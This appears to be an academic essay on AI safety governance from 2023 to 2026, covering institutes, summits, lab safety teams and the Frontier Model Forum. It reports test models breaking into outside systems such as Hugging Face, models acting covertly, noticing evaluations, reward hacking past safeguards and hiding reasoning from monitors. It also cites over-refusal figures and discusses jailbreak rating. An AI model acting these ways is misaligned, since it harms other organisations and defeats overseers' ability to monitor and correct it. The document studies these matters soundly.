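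OpenAI was already part of the AI industry when it released ChatGPT. Google had a comparable chatbot that it had not opened to the general public, and Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude. OpenAI broke with this restraint, so within the industry the release looks more like a breach of convention than a shock from outside. The public's response did come from outside, and even OpenAI does not seem to have expected it.

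Governments were outsiders too. Few politicians had to explain what they would do about advanced AI until voters, schools and employers started using ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's effects on money, company plans and press attention were visible within months, before any government had acted. They are better grounds for calling it a shock than the political contention that followed, which would make the argument circular. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, at least one of Quanta Magazine's interviewees went through much the same professional crisis, but neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT, which OpenAI describes as a sibling of ChatGPT, caused comparable political contention. The technology had improved since 2020, but the difference that mattered to politicians was probably that anyone could now try it for free.

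### The threat acquires sponsors

Investors saw ChatGPT as an opportunity, but the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, considered the race that followed a threat.

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm. OpenAI had recently said that it might be important "at some point" to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories used this statement to support their demand: "We agree. That point is now."

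More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, initially signed the open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and the total later reached 31,810. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. None of the leading laboratories paused, and Musk started xAI the same year.

The letter also failed to unite the companies' critics. Its first footnote cites a paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The four publicly objected to the letter, arguing that it focused on imagined future minds when companies were already harming people. This was the familiar divide between safety and ethics, at a time when unity might have mattered more than usual.

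Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the letter. In early May he confirmed that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade, and CNN reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks rather than criticise the company. His departure was the closest thing to an incumbent's defection in 2023. Hinton was 75 and gave up less than a younger researcher would have, but his work had helped make the industry possible, so it was hard to say he didn't understand it.

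On 30 May the heads of the companies joined in. The statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is a single sentence, which says that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The nonprofit kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign.

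### Which norms did they break?

HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* describes the May statement as a "coming-out" for some leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. At least one industry leader, Shane Legg, had already spoken publicly, calling AI the century's greatest risk in 2011. Still, executives rarely join together to warn the public that their industry's product might kill everyone. Among academics, the statement broke the convention of treating talk of extinction as fringe.

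The executives lost very little by breaking these conventions. The incumbents had ignored the March letter, which asked companies to stop doing something, and ten weeks later they endorsed the May statement, which expressed a concern but made no specific demand. Nobody organised anything like the Montgomery boycott, in which ordinary members of the field withheld something that the powerful needed. Engineers continued to train models, and customers kept signing up.

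Governments took up the threat most effectively. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect the models' weights from theft. Days later, four of the companies founded their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

In November Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to a report on Newswav, delegations including those of the United States and China agreed a declaration on the technology's risks, and Sunak announced a deal with companies on vetting models before release. Getting both countries to sign was a considerable diplomatic achievement, although the declaration was only meant to begin discussions.

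Even at this high point, not everyone accepted the organisers' definition of the threat. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. Tech Policy Press interprets this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety, and describes safety as a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups with different aims to work together without agreeing on what it means. This looseness made the coalition of 2023 possible, and also made it easy for a later government to keep the institutions but change their purpose.

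### What became of the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each created an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. Both have since lost the word "safety" from their names:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Latest name | Unchanged | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), 2026 |
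| Funding in 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15 million |
| Legal right to inspect models | None | None |
| Legal power to stop a release | None | None |

The British name change mostly marked a shift in emphasis from bias to crime and national security. AISI still calls itself a research organisation on the web page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. It has considerable influence for a body without formal powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and that OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses AISI found in their 2026 models but none that CAISI found.

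But AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or that anything will be done when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a power to halt a release. Relying on cooperation also gives AISI a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

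The American institute has had a harder time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. ExecutiveGov describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

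That order was odd because the centre had been publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and reporting the Chinese models' security flaws, which suited a government that wanted to win a race with China. Senator Ted Budd praised this work in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) and questioned the reported ban on publication. Meanwhile, a presidential order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role in judging models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the presidential order, the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Companies may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive the model.

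In 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but it did not act through the institute. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its findings carried little weight in the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, which could give them more influence over decisions but less independence.

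The institute's latest name follows a government-wide switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The technical work has changed less than the names, and the institute could easily have run its recent benchmark study under its original name as a safety institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with Scale AI, whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. The test covered about 30 leading models, which usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

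### The summits change their subject

The international meetings moved away from safety faster than the institutes did. At Seoul in May 2024, the organisers added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, though companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration, and Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit ended. In February 2026 India held an AI Impact Summit, which gave more attention to development and access.

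The 30 countries that attended Bletchley commissioned an International AI Safety Report, which survived these changes. The House of Lords Library explains that the report separates active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people stop supervising AI properly. The report gives governments a common description of the danger but doesn't oblige them to act.

### DeepSeek, a shock that helped the other side

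In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, excluding earlier research and the cost of buying chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, though its shares recovered within months.

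DeepSeek qualifies as a shock more clearly than most events, because it came from outside the American industry and its financial effect was obvious within a day. It also weakened the beliefs that American companies had a comfortable lead and that building a leading model required an enormous budget. Hardly anyone in power took it as a reason to slow AI development. Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, companies asked for tighter controls on chip exports, and supporters of open models claimed that their approach had won.

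Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the markets reacted, so the dates do not support blaming DeepSeek for that year's political turn against safety. The release did make the existing policy easier to defend, because anyone proposing restraint now had to answer the objection that China would catch up.

### The incidents of 2026

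The next candidate came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic reported four such cases between 30 July and 9 September, and judged that its models had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had also had an incident (Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*).

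These incidents had almost the opposite effects. They did not noticeably reduce investment, and Anthropic carried out its record share sale in November, but they damaged the legitimating belief that developers could contain their own models while testing them. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Narayan avoided a direct answer in a letter to another committee later that month, keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Amodei used the same attack to argue for slower development.

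In the United States the link is harder to establish. The White House finished designing its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities days after the first disclosures, but Trump had asked for that work in June, as Rozen (2026) notes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. By September the White House had not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

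Whether the incidents were exogenous again depends on the field, since they came from outside government but from the AI industry's own laboratories. The theory concentrates on disturbances from outside a field, so it explains less about how a field damages its own legitimacy. It explains fairly well why the damage became political. The companies admitted what had happened, and Britain already had committees, a minister and an institute ready to define it as a threat.

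### Did the window close?

The opportunity for a new settlement that ChatGPT's release created had arguably closed by 2025. Companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and let governments test their models, governments had agreed not to require them to, and both sides had largely stopped discussing anything stronger. British ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had stalled and the rules had still not appeared (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, incumbents had made concessions that changed the field without transforming it.

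Politicians returned to the subject six months later. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet, and that members of both parties in the US Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In September, Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to act as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

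On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Burnham set out what the agreement should contain. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
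- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham relied on a letter from AISI's directors, who wrote that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two small nonprofits had to define the threat from outside government in 2023, but by 2026 a state institute created in 2023 was doing so from inside. The first window therefore left a useful institution, even though it produced no binding rules.

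The obstacles are large. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. Other countries' reluctance could therefore delay rules in Britain. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising Politico in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within Britain.

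The United States and China have at least begun to talk. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary also announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that neither government put that agreement in writing after the talks.

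The evidence suggests that 2026 reopened the question, since ministers are again considering rules they dropped a year earlier, but it does not yet show that anyone will adopt them. Several heads of leading companies now say they want a slower pace, which makes conditions more favourable than in 2023. However, DeepSeek's success has also made the fear of losing to China more credible, which makes adoption harder.

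There is also less time. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait that long. Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks AI models can reliably complete had been doubling every five months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. Even at the older rate, models could complete tasks about five times as long by the time the leaders meet.

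## Safety teams inside the leading laboratories

Until governments adopt binding rules, the people best placed to stop a dangerous model work for the company that is training it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ researchers to find out how their models could cause severe harm and to prevent it. This section treats each company as a field. Its incumbents are the executives and the teams that build and sell models, and safety staff compete with them for computing power, jobs and a say in releases.

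### What the job offers

Safety researchers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They also train models to behave as intended, design safeguards against misuse and investigate accidents. In the 2026 open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their jobs at OpenAI. Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and look for signs of trouble. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped run a programme of "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

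Outsiders could do little of this work. Companies often hide a model's raw reasoning from customers, and usually only staff can compare versions from different stages of training or study a model months before its release. Companies also have far more computing power than universities, and they pay well. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a 2018 report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

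Many researchers join lab safety teams mainly for the influence. Someone who finds a flaw can take it straight to the people who can fix it, and may persuade them to delay a release.

### What the employer controls

A leading laboratory decides which questions its safety researchers study, what they publish and whom they may talk to. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay protects commercial secrets, but it can also keep outsiders from checking findings about risk.

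Some companies also discourage criticism. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the outside experts who grade AI companies criticised Meta for enforcing a similar agreement.

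Control over topics is harder to observe. A researcher who expects a manager to reject a project may never propose it, and nobody outside the company will know.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made its biggest promise to safety researchers in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had helped develop RLHF. The team gave itself four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem.

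The words "so far" limited the promise to a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 supply of computing power. If the supply doubled every year, that amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and only 1.25 per cent after four, though it would still have been very large for safety research.

The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, mistakes included. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 had recovered:

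share recovered = (m − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, s is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers, and m is its score after training on the weak model's answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60, and GPT-4 scores 90 with correct answers and 84 with the weak model's. GPT-4 has then recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80 per cent. The team came close to this figure on some language tasks by training GPT-4 to favour its own answer when it differed from the weak model's. GPT-4 recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Few outsiders could have run the experiment, because it required retraining GPT-4.

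Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never delivered the 20 per cent. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

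The team could not enforce the promise, because the executives who had made it also allocated the computers. Leike moved to Anthropic, and John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work, followed him in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that summer that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to 16.

### Two more closures and a trial

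In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led it, resigned so that he could publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The loss was smaller than the team's name suggests, because its six or seven members mainly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

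Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk in his lawsuit against the company in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said her team worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She had also seen OpenAI shift its focus from research toward products, and she thought the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. The newspaper's account of her testimony dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but the team ended several months earlier.

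OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required massive computing power. She agreed that commercial products did, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Her answer is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint, because his kind of research needed large models and many chips, and OpenAI relied on investors who expected products in return.

The jury also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury never ruled on whether the assumption was true, because it decided that Musk had sued too late.

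Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and OpenAI still employs many safety researchers. But Fligstein and McAdam stress that people who want change need an organisation behind them. Safety researchers can bargain with executives more effectively as a team with its own budget and a well-known leader than when the company has scattered them among other groups.

### The dismissals of October 2026

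OpenAI brought in METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

OpenAI has not explained its reasons in detail. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI added that its work required a high degree of trust. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune,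 but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers give different accounts of what each of them did:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that she once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
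- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter states that senior OpenAI executives and board members knew about this, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on 1 September. They write that the article damaged their work.

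An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a researcher can break a sensible rule while doing valuable work. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. That makes an honest mistake more likely, and it makes dismissal without warning seem harsh.

Whoever is right, cautious colleagues will probably tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow if OpenAI won't explain what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

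### Who can delay a release

Formal authority differs among the three companies. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's index, whose seven reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal safety authority | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council and other review bodies | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Power over releases | Leaders can override the group; a board-level committee can stop a release | Unclear whether any body can stop one without executives | Officer decides jointly with the chief executive |
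| Overall grade | C | C | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | B− |
| Governance and accountability | C | C− | B |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D+ |

At Google DeepMind, Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which the company said in 2025 makes recommendations. Anca Dragan, a vice-president, runs safety and alignment. Both are senior, but the reviewers could not work out who could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and they recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

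Anthropic has had such an officer for several years, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in 2024. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The person responsible for safety is therefore more senior than at the other two companies, though a founder also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

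Team sizes are harder to compare, because companies define safety work differently. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39 per cent the previous year and by another 37 per cent so far that year. Kokotajlo's estimate from the same month implies that OpenAI's equivalent staff had almost halved. Anthropic divides the work among groups for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing, so a figure for any one of them would understate the total. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

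A large safety team may also have little authority. If executives can overrule it, adding staff improves the advice they receive but doesn't limit what they can do.

### What insiders have achieved

Some safety research needs a company's cooperation. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an experiment in which they trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests that tempted models to act covertly, OpenAI's o3 did so 13 per cent of the time before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers could read the models' private reasoning, and found that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better because they recognised the tests.

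According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news summary, OpenAI has published an account of how it measures alignment, which reports that each generation of models recognises more often when it is being evaluated. This finding casts doubt on OpenAI's own safety tests, so a company that cared only about its image would have little reason to publish it.

Safety researchers have also got rival companies to cooperate. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results, including some that favoured the other company. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more things up. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but judged that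 o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models.

On 5 December 2026 the two companies jointly announced a danger they had found by testing unreleased models. FORSMILE reports that researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government and withheld the methods. An outside researcher with access only to public models might have found the weaknesses later, possibly after a criminal had.

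Delays are the best evidence of safety teams' influence, because they cost money. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that in September OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model, and Anthropic has delayed the main training of a recent model to allow more work on security. But safety teams aren't responsible for every delay. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

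### Models that staff are afraid to release

The index's reviewers were unimpressed overall. Anthropic led five of the six categories, but no company earned more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophe and loss of control. The reviewers complained that all three leading laboratories, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. They also argued that research on interpretability and on monitoring models' reasoning mostly helps detect problems rather than prevent them.

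The graders are probably severe. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for the 2023 pause, and the panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both prominent critics of the race between the companies. The comparison between companies is more reliable than the absolute grades, since the same people marked every company. The grades also leave out the Hugging Face attack and the delays that autumn, which came after the cut-off date.

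Insiders have since given a similar warning. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources to report that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most capable models. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models.

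Her sources describe two technical difficulties. More capable models are better at reward hacking, which can include getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful as cheating becomes more sophisticated.

The two dozen people who told a reporter about their fears are a small fraction of the companies' staff and may be more worried than their colleagues. But senior people have said similar things in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

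The Axios report also supports the case for working inside the laboratories. Both companies have withheld models that would presumably sell very well, and safety staff probably helped to persuade them. However, Mills notes that unreleased models caused the Hugging Face attack. A team that can only delay a release has no control over what a model does while colleagues test it or use it for research.

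Some employees favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies permanently. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before making a model widely available to staff.

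Power inside the companies has changed less than their research has. Safety staff can produce evidence that executives find hard to ignore, but the executives usually still decide what to do about it. The companies have mostly absorbed the safety researchers. Anthropic is a partial exception because several of its executives were safety researchers, which makes it harder to say which group absorbed the other.

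### Do employees still have leverage?

Employees who cannot veto a decision can still threaten to leave. In 2019 Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. Belfield based much of his analysis on this scarcity, using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", meaning leaving an organisation, and "voice", meaning staying and trying to change it. Voice is more effective when an employer knows that losing employees would harm the organisation.

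Belfield thought AI workers had several advantages: companies could not easily replace them or keep operating with only a few of them, consumer businesses feared bad publicity, and researchers who met at the same few conferences shared strong professional norms. He cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they considered harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. AI workers' main weaknesses were low union membership and non-disclosure agreements, which could silence people even after they left.

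His best example was Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. When Google agreed to classified military work in 2026, about a fifth as many employees signed a protest letter. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also abandoned their bans on military work, so objectors had fewer labs to move to.

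The largest recent letter was less confrontational. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, about a third of the total. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their support gave the statement more weight in Washington, but it also shows that the letter did not demand that management stop anything. Nobody threatened to leave.

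Safety researchers continue to resign, and Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week in February. Such departures attract attention, but they can weaken voice inside the company. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and those who remain may object less. When Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, OpenAI lost two of the people best able to argue with its executives.

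Employees with scarce skills are also better protected. Companies still compete for people who can make models more capable, and Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Safety researchers are in a weaker position, because thousands of people apply for a small number of places in the field. A company might also try less hard to keep a safety researcher whose work slows it down.

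Automation could weaken every employee's bargaining position. Belfield assumed that AI companies would continue to depend on highly skilled people, but *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company whose models do most of the research could keep operating after losing many of its staff. Employees who think they may need to refuse to work on a dangerous model therefore have a reason to bargain for formal powers now, while their refusal would still matter.

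On balance, staff leverage over safety seems to have weakened since 2020, although employees can still be powerful collectively. More than 700 OpenAI employees helped force Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to resign. Nobody has yet organised a threat on that scale to stop a model. That would be much harder, because staff agreed that they wanted their company to survive but disagree about how dangerous its models are.

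Outside auditors may give worried employees another way to be heard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor with legal backing could act on a warning that managers had ignored, but employees will have to believe they can talk to auditors without losing their jobs.

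## The Frontier Model Forum and other bodies that govern the field from within

Outside auditors need standards to check a company against, and so far the companies have written many of these standards themselves. They do much of this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum is a governance unit of the AI industry, so Fligstein and McAdam would expect it to side with incumbents whatever its official purpose.

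### What the Forum is

The founders' joint announcement, which Anthropic (2023) published, listed four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting applications for problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped the fourth and now concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Amazon and Meta joined the founders in May 2024, and these six companies were still the only members in June 2026.

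The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, and members' fees pay for the Forum's work. Anthropic alone took in $3 million about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The report gives no headcount, but a budget of that size can't pay for a large staff. Chris Meserole has run the Forum since October 2023, when the companies announced his appointment in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

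The founders also set up an AI Safety Fund, which has grown to $12 million with help from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund, which brought the grants closer to the companies whose products the research examines.

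### What it produces

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. Four of the technical reports, published between April and August 2025, explain how to run a safety framework, including how to test for dangerous abilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and work with outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, covers hacking.

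The Forum's latest release is a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The aim is for companies to fix the most dangerous ones first. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invited outside comments until 21 December 2026.

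Some of the Frontier Model Forum's work is confidential. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members take part in this exchange. Eleven months later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading developers. Outsiders can't check how much the companies shared or whether any of them withheld embarrassing information.

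### Does it protect its members?

A company can join the Frontier Model Forum only if it can build or deploy leading models at scale, which excludes universities, civil society groups and small developers. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to publicly acknowledge the risks, have a safety process that may delay a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The original definition of a frontier model required abilities beyond those of the most advanced existing models, so no existing model could qualify. Under the current definition, a model must outperform every model that has been widely available for at least a year. Several companies outside the Forum, including Musk's, could probably meet that standard, but it isn't public whether any of them has applied.

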